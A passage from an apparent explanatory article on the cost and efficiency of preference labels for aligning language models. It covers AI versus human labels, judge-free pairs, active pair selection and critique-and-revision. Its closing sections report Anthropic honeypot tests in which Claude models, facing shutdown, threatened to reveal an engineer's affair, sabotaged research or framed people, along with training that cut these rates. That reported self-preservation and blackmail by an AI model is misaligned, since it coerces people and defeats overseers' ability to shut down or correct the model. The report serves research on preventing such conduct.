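Nearly all the benefit of AI labels comes from the first few hundred dollars, because the error that remains after that comes from the judge's bias, which more labels don't reduce. Human labels do much worse at small budgets but keep improving as spending grows. According to the formula, making AI labels ten times cheaper shifts the budget at which human labels overtake them by less than 1%, since AI labels already cost almost nothing compared with human ones. Halving the judge's bias quadruples that budget. A developer who expects to stay with AI labels should therefore spend on a better judge before buying more labels.

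On a scale from −1 to +1, a bias of 0.01 means that the judge picks the replies in question only half a percentage point more often than people do. Four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* chose markdown at least 17 points more often than people, which makes b at least 0.34. The crossing for that one question would be about $11, or nine human labels. Nine labels would not be enough to align a model, because real preference training learns thousands of patterns at once and b stands for a blend of them. Still, the estimate suggests that human labels are most useful where the judge is known to be wrong (the next section covers how to choose those items).

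The model fails in two places. Under its assumptions, human labels always win eventually, yet on summaries they did not. One possible reason is that the scores came from an LLM judge, so that "true" quality meant whatever that judge liked. Measured that way, human labels have a bias of their own, b_h, and the crossing moves to

B = s² (c_h − c_a) / (b² − b_h²)

If b_h is as large as b, the curves never cross. They would also never cross if the older summaries lowered the human-trained models' performance, as they may have done.

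The model also fails to explain the results of mixing. With b = 0.01, it predicts that putting 99% of $13,000 into human labels and pooling the two sets would cut the error by about a quarter compared with either source alone. No value of b makes that mixture worse than both sources. But Llama's summaries were worse after training on the mixture than on either source alone, so something outside the model must have gone wrong. Pooling two datasets with different styles evidently has effects beyond averaging their labels. Answer length may be a clue, since the models trained on mixed summaries wrote only 37 tokens on average, far fewer than models trained on either source alone.

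### Pairs that need no judge

Judging accounted for almost the whole cost of Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed this step in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They had two small models of different sizes answer the same prompts, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. For the headache question, a 3-billion-parameter model might ask about fever while a 1.5-billion-parameter one just recommends rest. These labels cost nothing, though some will be wrong.

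Geng and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose makers had built preference data from 271,000 prompts. The original answers came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000, or nearly four cents a prompt. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but replaced the answers with pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, labeling the 3B model's answer as better. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3B model itself scored 57.5, about the same as the starting model. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9.

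It may seem odd that a model can learn from answers no better than its own. In SFT it generally cannot, because SFT copies whatever it is given. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so it can push the model past both. Geng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average to begin with:

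| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

The second row shows that the method is powerful but risky. The model learned to add more headings without learning a limit, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

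Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each such model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. That difference always points partly towards the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error, but in a space with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's errors, so the student improves if training stops in time.

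Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training the student model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the student's own, training the student away from the rejected one also suppresses good behaviour.

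The Allen Institute for AI used this method at scale to train its open model family, Olmo 3. For each of 200,000 prompts, the developers paired a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B (*Olmo 3*, 2025). More SFT on the larger model's answers made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs helped. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, from 69.1 to 78.6. The safety score rose only from 64.8 to 65.3, which is roughly what one would expect, since a larger model is reliably better at mathematics but not necessarily safer. For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, the developers added pairs scored by an LLM judge and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

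More recent results are less favourable. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with an Olmo 2 preference dataset in which an LLM judge had ranked answers from many models. They then regenerated the answers with single pairs of models. Training on the original data raised a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14.

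Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as in quality. If the larger model has some stylistic feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller in a share p_r, then a guesser who looks only at that feature picks the "better" answer with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller in 30%. Bullet points alone then predict 70% of the labels, and the model in training can learn to write bullet points instead of better answers. More pairs from the same two models do not help, because the gap stays the same, just as b does in the crossing model. In the real data, Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer 82% of the time when paired with Qwen3 0.6B, whereas the preferred answer in the judged dataset was longer only 55% of the time. On mathematics problems, a classifier given only formatting could distinguish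 one pair of models perfectly. During training, models fitted the single-pair labels about 27 points more accurately than the judged ones but improved less on benchmarks.

Three of the four models that Curci and colleagues trained improved more when nine models wrote the answers, still without a judge. The average gain for Gemma 2 2B, for instance, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Training on the judged data still produced much larger gains.

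These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the judged data for a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, 55.0 to 54.8. The two groups used different pairs of models to write the answers and mostly trained different models. Curci and colleagues did include Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, the pair that worked for Olmo 3, but with reasoning mode off. The choice of model pair matters a great deal, and a developer who skips the judge has no cheap way to know in advance which pair will work. Judging a few hundred pairs of answers before training, and checking whether length or formatting predicts the label, would cost a few dollars.

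Labelling without a judge still relies on human labour. Geng and colleagues started from the same model that wrote Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic data, and that model had already been trained on answers by people and by GPT-4o. The cost of that earlier work is not included in the price of either the free label or the one-cent pair.

### Small models as labellers

An AI labeller can also be much smaller than the judges described so far. When Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller, agreement with people on summaries dropped to 62.7%. People still preferred the resulting model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large labeller. That difference could be due to chance.

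Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained language models with 125 million to 500 million parameters to predict human preferences, using 30% of the labels in a dataset. The small model then labelled the other 70% for DPO training of a larger model. Each pair counted in proportion to the labeller's confidence:

C = 2 · (σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer) − 0.5)

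Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. A score gap of 1.2 gives a weight of 0.54, and a gap of 0.1 gives only 0.05, so pairs with similar scores hardly affect training. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this method beat DPO with human labels, even when the labeller had learned from only 20% of those labels.

A small model's labels can be less noisy than the ones it learned from, plausibly because it picks up patterns that recur across thousands of pairs and cannot reproduce one-off mistakes. But Afzali and colleagues scored their models with another reward model, not with people, and ran each experiment once. The saving is also smaller than it sounds for a developer who has no labels yet, because 20% of that dataset is 34,000 human labels, which would cost about $12,000 at 36 cents each and $44,000 at $1.30. The method suits a developer who already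 owns a large labelled dataset, or can use a public one, and has many new pairs to label.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested an even cheaper labeller on the same Anthropic data: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Four human annotators compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on 50,000 original labels, with 250 comparisons for each pairing. They preferred the models trained on the probe's labels when training used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of always widening it. With DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the models trained on the probe's labels did worse than those trained on the original labels but better than those trained on random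 ones.

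## Getting more from each human label

Labels from a language model are so cheap that developers rarely need to ration them. Human labels cost between 36 cents and tens of dollars each, and much of that money is spent on pairs of responses that a language model would have labeled correctly for less. A developer can get more from each human label by collecting labels while the model trains, choosing which pairs people see, or giving people only the pairs that a language model probably mislabeled.

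### Collecting labels during training

In the standard procedure, people label answers from the starting model, and training begins once all the labels are in. The model soon writes better answers than the ones people compared, so the labels have less and less to do with its current mistakes. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that updates the language model and the reward model after every 64 labels. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already gone through SFT. Each round has four steps:

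1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the system picks two of the 16 answers, and a labeller chooses the better one.
3. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 new choices.
4. The language model takes a training step on the labelled pairs and on the answers that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest. It also trains on 64 further prompts that have reward model scores but no labels.

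Picking the pair in step 2 requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. To get one, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks, called heads, on top of the shared language model. Each head sums the outputs of two small networks, one trained and one with fixed random weights. The fixed networks all differ, so the heads give different scores until the trained networks have enough labels to compensate. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head estimates the probability that the first answer wins, and the system requests a label for the pair whose 100 probabilities vary most. The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's size.

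One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads varied least on the response pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would be wasted, and most on the pair "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline training, which collects all the labels before training starts, reached with 200,000. At 36 cents a label, that is less than $7,200 instead of $72,000. The tenfold gain comes from both updating the models as labels arrive and choosing which pairs of answers to label. When Asghari and colleagues kept the frequent updates but picked the two answers at random, the model still did much better than with offline training, so choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the gain.

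Frequent updates had a known problem, which was that the model improved for a while and then collapsed. The cause probably lies in how the training signal treats good and bad answers. If the reward model gives Answer A a probability p of beating Answer B, the signal for A is p − ½. For the headache question, with p at 77%, A gets +0.27 and B gets −0.27. These look balanced, but A's probability can never rise above 1, while B's log-probability can fall without limit, and the probability that B loses can go to any other text, including nonsense. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

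signal = p − ½ + ε

With ε at 0.05 (an illustrative value), A would get +0.32 and B −0.22, so training pushes more strongly towards good answers than away from bad ones. Adding ε prevented the collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also prevented it, but gave a lower win rate.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model. The best version did somewhat better than offline training but fell well short of the full method. A likely reason is that a reward model can score answers nobody has labelled, as it does for half the prompts in every round. (A later section covers when a reward model is worth training.)

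### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels collected their way would match one billion collected offline. They fitted a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. To find how many offline labels match n online ones, set the two win rates equal and solve:

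(n_online / a_online)^(−b_online) = (n_offline / a_offline)^(−b_offline)

n_offline = a_offline · (n_online / a_online)^(b_online / b_offline)

The number of offline labels needed to match n online labels therefore grows as n^ρ, where ρ = b_online / b_offline. The gain, n_offline / n_online, grows as n^(ρ−1). Going from 20,000 labels to one million multiplies n by 50, and the projected gain rises 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. So 50^(ρ−1) = 100, which gives ρ = 1 + ln 100 / ln 50, or about 2.2.

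The result is very sensitive to ρ. The table keeps the gain at 10 for 20,000 labels and changes only the ratio.

| ρ | Gain at one million labels | Matching offline labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 71 | 71 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the offline curve about 5,000 times beyond its data. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. If offline training levelled off at 80%, no number of offline labels would match the better method, and the gain would be meaningless. A billion labels would also cost $360 million, more than anyone would pay. The tenfold gain is more useful because it comes from measured results.

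Even that number involved no human labellers. The choices came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers and picked a winner at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The same simulator was used to calculate the win rates, so any odd preferences in it counted as quality. Offline training could benefit from this too, but a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster also learns the odd ones faster.

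Real raters could shrink the gain. The simulator's errors follow exactly the formula that the reward model is based on, while people get tired, interpret guidelines differently and find some pairs harder than others. The pairs that the heads disagree on may well be hard for people too. Suppose that selecting them lowered agreement between raters from 72.6% to 63%. By the rule of thumb from the section on label prices, a label would then be worth 0.26 of a clean one instead of 0.45, and a tenfold gain would become roughly sixfold. Real raters are also slower. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, so if raters needed an hour for each round, the hardware would be mostly idle for 13 days.

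### Choosing which pairs to label

Choosing pairs well is a separate problem from updating often, and researchers have proposed many rules for it. The rules differ in their criteria for which pairs are worth labeling. Suppose a partly trained reward model estimates the score gap between the two answers in each of four pairs, with a margin of error for each estimate.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Rule that picks this pair |
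|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 ± 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | Smallest estimated gap |
| 2 | 1.0 ± 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Winner most in doubt |
| 3 | 2.0 ± 1.8 | 0.2 to 3.8 | Widest margin of error |
| 4 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Largest plausible gap |

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling pair 2. Pair 3 has a wider margin of error, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. The results for the four pairs are 0.3, 0.5, −0.2 and −2.0. The 100 heads would lead to the same choice, because they measure disagreement about which response wins, not about the responses' scores.

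Zhao and Jun proved how many labels this can save in a simple case, where a reward model must learn d separate patterns, all strong except one with a small strength ε. A rule that only narrows the margins of error treats all the patterns about equally, so it keeps collecting labels on the strong ones until the direction of the weak one is clear. That takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule drops each pattern once its direction is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 patterns and ε at 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels for the first rule and 200 for the new one.

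The improvements were smaller on real data. Using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, Zhao and Jun trained a scoring layer on a frozen two-billion-parameter model, adding labels 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on pairs selected by their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on pairs selected at random or by four other rules. When each reward model was used to pick the best of eight answers to new prompts, those trained with their rule picked better answers on average in every comparison, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model with these reward models, and they say the effect of doing so remains an open question.

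Swiss chess tournaments use a related idea. Each player meets an opponent with a similar score, because a match between the best and worst players would reveal little. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) pairs answers this way and measures the value of a comparison as p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one answer has a 90% chance. In a simulation with 100 items of hidden quality, the method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

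That sevenfold saving will not carry over to most preference data. The simulation tested how quickly one small set of 100 items, which form only 4,950 pairs, can be ranked very precisely, with about 50 comparisons per item. Preference datasets usually have thousands of prompts with one or a few comparisons each, and nobody compares answers to different prompts. The method suits a developer who has to rank a fixed list, such as 100 candidate answers to one important question.

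A developer can also choose which answers to label without using a reward model. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) had a model write up to 128 answers to each prompt and selected two for labelling. They looked for two answers that resembled the rest, on the theory that typical answers are usually sound, but differed from each other. A reward model, rather than people, then supplied all the labels. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, DPO on the selected pairs gave a win rate of about 60% over the SFT model, compared with 57% to 58% for random pairs and 55% for pairs chosen for typicality alone. The method also helped on harmlessness but showed no clear gain on helpfulness.

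Generating 128 answers costs about a fifth of a cent, far less than a human label. This assumes 200 tokens per answer and the price of eight cents per million output tokens from the earlier synthetic data example.

### Informative labels and useful training pairs

In the largest comparison of selection rules, the best results came from pairs like pair 4 in the table, which seem like the worst ones to ask about because the winner is hardly in doubt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open models answer each prompt. A reward model with many heads estimated the quality of every answer, a selection rule picked two, and an LLM judge labelled them. After each batch, the reward model trained on the new labels. Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset of about 60,000 pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately,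 a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points, on four benchmarks for DPO and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Selection rule | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are each likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
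| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no label | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Labeling the most uncertain pairs worked worse for DPO than labeling random ones. A label on a close pair may be very informative for a reward model, but DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, which is small in a close pair. Selection rules that look for the best answer have a similar weakness, because they end up comparing two strong answers. DPO works better when the gap between the answers is large, as Geng and colleagues had also found.

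The two large-gap rules needed only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs to beat DPO trained on 60,000 random pairs. Much of their advantage comes from the AlpacaEval 2 chat test. Without it, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 8.3 for "likely best against likely worst" and from 4.6 to 3.6 for random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

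The label-free method from the previous section, shown in the last row of the table, did slightly better after DPO than any method that used paid labels. This suggests that for DPO most of the benefit of a large-gap pair comes from the answers, since the label is easy to guess. A developer who plans to use DPO on common tasks may not need to buy many human labels. But the label-free pairs produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because the same two models wrote every pair.

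### When random choice does as well

Selection does not always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the model writes new answers throughout training and an AI judge labels them. The method selected the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the score that DPO implicitly gives each answer. The experiments covered four models of up to seven billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long.

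This rule also favors large gaps, so the result seems to contradict Melikidze and colleagues. The results probably differ because the answers came from different pools. Thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very bad answers to the same prompt, so a rule can find pairs with large gaps. One model's answers to a prompt are roughly similar in quality, so few pairs have a large gap. Asghari and colleagues also drew all 16 answers from one model, but they used a separate reward model built to measure uncertainty, and their tenfold gain is over offline training, not random pairs.

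Oh and colleagues did find one benefit of selecting pairs. When they trained the small Gemma 2B model for harmlessness with random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With selected pairs, accuracy hardly changed. The effect was much smaller in stronger models.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some rules for choosing which answers to compare can keep selecting uninformative pairs for an extremely long time. These rules pick answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a reference answer, but then compare two of them with each other, which doesn't show how either compares with the reference.

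A simple calculation shows when selection is worth its cost. Suppose that one selected label does the work of g random ones, a label costs c, and selecting it costs s in computing. The selected label costs c + s and replaces labels worth g · c, so selection pays if

s < (g − 1) · c

If g is 2, a developer can spend up to the price of a label on selecting it: 36 cents for a crowd label, $4 for a lawyer's label and one cent for an AI label. If g is 1, as Oh and colleagues found, selection isn't worth paying for. Nearly all of these experiments estimated the savings using AI labels, though the savings would matter mainly for human ones.

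### Leaving the easy pairs to a language model

People and language models tend to make mistakes on different items, so a developer can send each pair to whichever is likely to label it better. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system from the Allen Institute for AI that learns to do this. The researchers built MultiPref, a dataset of over 10,000 pairs with labels from both people and GPT-4. They then made many versions of the dataset, varying which pairs carried the human label, trained a reward model on each version, and tested each model on the RewardBench benchmark.

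A performance predictor trained on these results predicts the RewardBench score from counts, such as how many of the human-labelled pairs have long prompts or two very similar answers. The predictor is a quadratic regression, so it can represent a benefit that levels off as people label more pairs of one kind. The router then generates many ways to divide the pairs between people and GPT-4, scores each one with the predictor, and keeps the best. This takes almost no computing because it doesn't train any more reward models.

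On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human dataset, and similar patterns appeared on other preference datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. The headache question is short and clear but carries some medical risk, so it looks like a good candidate for a human label.

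The 37% figure leaves out the cost of building the predictor, which required human labels for the whole of MultiPref. It also depends on one benchmark, RewardBench. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on seven newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. A router that maximises RewardBench scores may therefore be partly overfitting to that benchmark.

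Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI's labeling mistakes directly. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they then subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly chose Answer B for the headache question. The reward model was trained on thousands of other labels in which careful answers won, so it may still give A 2.0 and B 0.8. The difference is −1.2, a sign that the label is probably wrong.

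Sorting all the pairs by this difference gives a curve that falls steeply, flattens out, and falls steeply again. The first bend, the "elbow", marks the end of the pairs on which the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o. The second, the "knee", marks the start of the doubtful ones. If the elbow is at +2.5, the system automatically flips the label on every pair below −2.5, and people start labelling from −2.5. The headache pair, at −1.2, could go to a person. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels at a safe distance from the knee. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

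Xu and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the finished models' outputs with the SFT model's.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
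| All human, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, cleaned labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

People labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs (about 9,700) and 7% of the summary pairs (about 6,500). These percentages are low partly because the researchers ran the procedure on only a random quarter of each dataset, where people labelled about a quarter of the pairs, and used the reward model for the rest. A developer with only 10,000 pairs therefore can't assume that 600 human labels would be enough.

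The "human" labels were also unusually clean. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human labels in existing datasets, then flipped every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They used the resulting labels as the human answers throughout the experiment. This favours a method that uses a reward model to find errors, because the labels treated as correct already agree with a reward model. If the flips corrected real mistakes, a real labeller's error rate e would be 20% to 25%, and each label would be worth 0.25 to 0.36 of a clean one by the rule of thumb (1 − 2e)². The share of human labels needed would then be nearer 20% to 25% than 6% to 7%, which is still a large saving.

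Targeting human labels worked here, although splitting a budget between human and synthetic pairs had failed in the equal-budget experiment. In that experiment, the two sources covered different prompts, so the human labels never corrected an AI label, whereas Xu and colleagues kept the same pairs and changed only the labels. It also matters which pairs people check. If GPT-4o mislabels 25,000 of 100,000 pairs, people who check 6,000 at random will find about 1,500 mistakes. If targeting selects 6,000 pairs of which 60% are mislabeled, they will find 3,600.

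But even 3,600 corrections leave 21,400 mistakes, so finding errors is only part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues tested this on the dialogue data with a weaker AI labeller, GPT-4o mini. The first reward model predicted 75.0% of the test labels, and five rounds of targeted human labels raised this to 87.7%. It reached only 75.8%, almost the same as with no human labels, when the researchers collected as many human labels but did not repeat them in the training data or remove the doubtful AI labels. A few thousand corrections have little effect when many more similar, uncorrected pairs still train the model to do the opposite. A developer who mixes the two sources should therefore give the human labels extra weight and discard the AI labels that they make doubtful.

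Human labels can also guide AI labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues had people label a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, checking factual claims with search engines and code by running it. They trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair, they then retrieved similar unlabelled pairs for a group of language models to label. They retrieved eight pairs if the reward model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.6 brought in four pairs and a p of 0.9 only one. The labelling prompts included similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

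Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs, and an automatic stage expanded the set to 26 million. The resulting reward model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. Labels made this carefully must cost far more than 36 cents each, but each one determines how the language models label several other pairs.

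## Examples and documents the model writes for itself

Preference labels show which of two answers is better, but a person or a model still has to write a good answer. An expert demonstration can cost $14 or far more. A language model can write one for a fraction of a cent, but it learns very little from training on its usual answers. Developers can instead give the model help while it writes, such as a written principle or a chance to revise, and then leave that help out of the training data so that the model learns to give the better answer without it.

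### Critique and revision

The supervised stage of Constitutional AI made this approach well known in 2022. Bai and colleagues picked a principle at random from their list for each round of criticism and rewriting, and a reply could go through several rounds. They left the principles and critiques out of the training data.

Suppose a model answers the headache question with Answer B. Asked to check the reply for possible harm, it writes that headaches don't always pass and that the reply leaves out warning signs such as a stiff neck. Its rewrite is then close to Answer A. The demonstration takes three short outputs instead of one. At 200 tokens each and 59 cents per million output tokens, the price of the 32-billion-parameter judge in the earlier example, they cost about 0.04 cents in total. But the method works only if the model has already learned the relevant facts, because a principle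 about harm won't teach it that a stiff neck matters.

### Reasons as well as actions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version that Anthropic used to fix a specific failure. In one of the company's tests, a Claude model handling email for a fictional organisation learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Such tests are called honeypots because they offer the model a harmful shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4 took the shortcut 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Almost all of its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think it fell back on habits from pretraining when it had to act as an agent.

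The researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the test. An LLM judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had declined the shortcut. Although every example showed the right behaviour, SFT on them cut the rate of taking the shortcut only to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's existing reward model was even less effective. The researchers then had the model write answers with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. These answers gave ethical reasons for declining, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

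| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The gap between 15% and 3% may be partly due to how much of each answer concerns the decision, since SFT corrects every token. If 30 tokens of a 1,000-token answer decline to sabotage a rival and the rest are routine work, only those 30 corrections concern the decision. The share is much larger when the answer includes the reasoning behind the decision.

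The last row of the table comes from a different kind of data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating the easily reversible measures while keeping people in charge of the rest. The pipeline that produced this data has six steps:

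1. Split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its models should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for instance by cutting background that a real user would leave out.
5. Have Claude answer, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
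6. Show the whole exchange and the relevant section of the constitution to a new instance of Claude, which rewrites the answer to fit that section more closely.

Step 6 repeats the critique and revision, and most of the reduction in misaligned actions depended on it. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely below the untreated model's 22%. Leaving out step 4 gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result.

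### Why data unlike the test generalised better

A model can learn to pass a honeypot test either by giving more weight to honesty and oversight, or by recognising the set-up (a threatened shutdown, a rival system, a convenient secret) and declining whenever those features appear. Training on near copies of the test rewards both equally. The advice data contains no threatened AI and no tools, so recognising the set-up can't explain the improvement, and whatever the model learned must apply more widely.

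Results on other tests support this. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better on Anthropic's broader automated alignment assessment than models trained on either honeypot set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot data. Training on near copies of a test also makes the test less useful, because a low rate of misbehaviour on it is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

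However, the comparison changes both the situations and how the answers were produced. The advice answers were rewritten, while the honeypot answers had only the extra instructions and a filter. Without rewriting, the advice data gave 19% and the honeypot data about 3%, although the honeypot set was about ten times as large. The 28-fold saving in tokens therefore comes from both the unfamiliar situations and the rewritten answers together. Rewriting the honeypot answers in the same way would show how much each part contributes.

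The saving is also small in dollars. At an illustrative $15 per million output tokens, generating 82 million fewer tokens saves $1,230, or under $4,000 if the pipeline generates everything three times. A few days of a researcher's time would cost more. The better reason to choose the advice data is that it improved behaviour beyond the test.

Adding variety to existing prompts can be cheaper still. Kutasov and colleagues took RL prompts about harmful requests and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model never needed, leaving the users' messages unchanged. Honeypot scores improved noticeably faster with these prompts than with the plain versions.

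### Documents about intended behaviour

Demonstrations cover particular cases, but a developer can also describe the intended behaviour in general, in documents that resemble web text. The model is then trained to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split each into subtypes. One subtype was a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. Claude then wrote several documents for each subtype, and a new instance revised them. The documents discussed the constitution from many angles, and some criticised it. Claude also wrote stories about an AI that behaves well, including how it reaches its decisions. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many covered ordinary difficult conversations.

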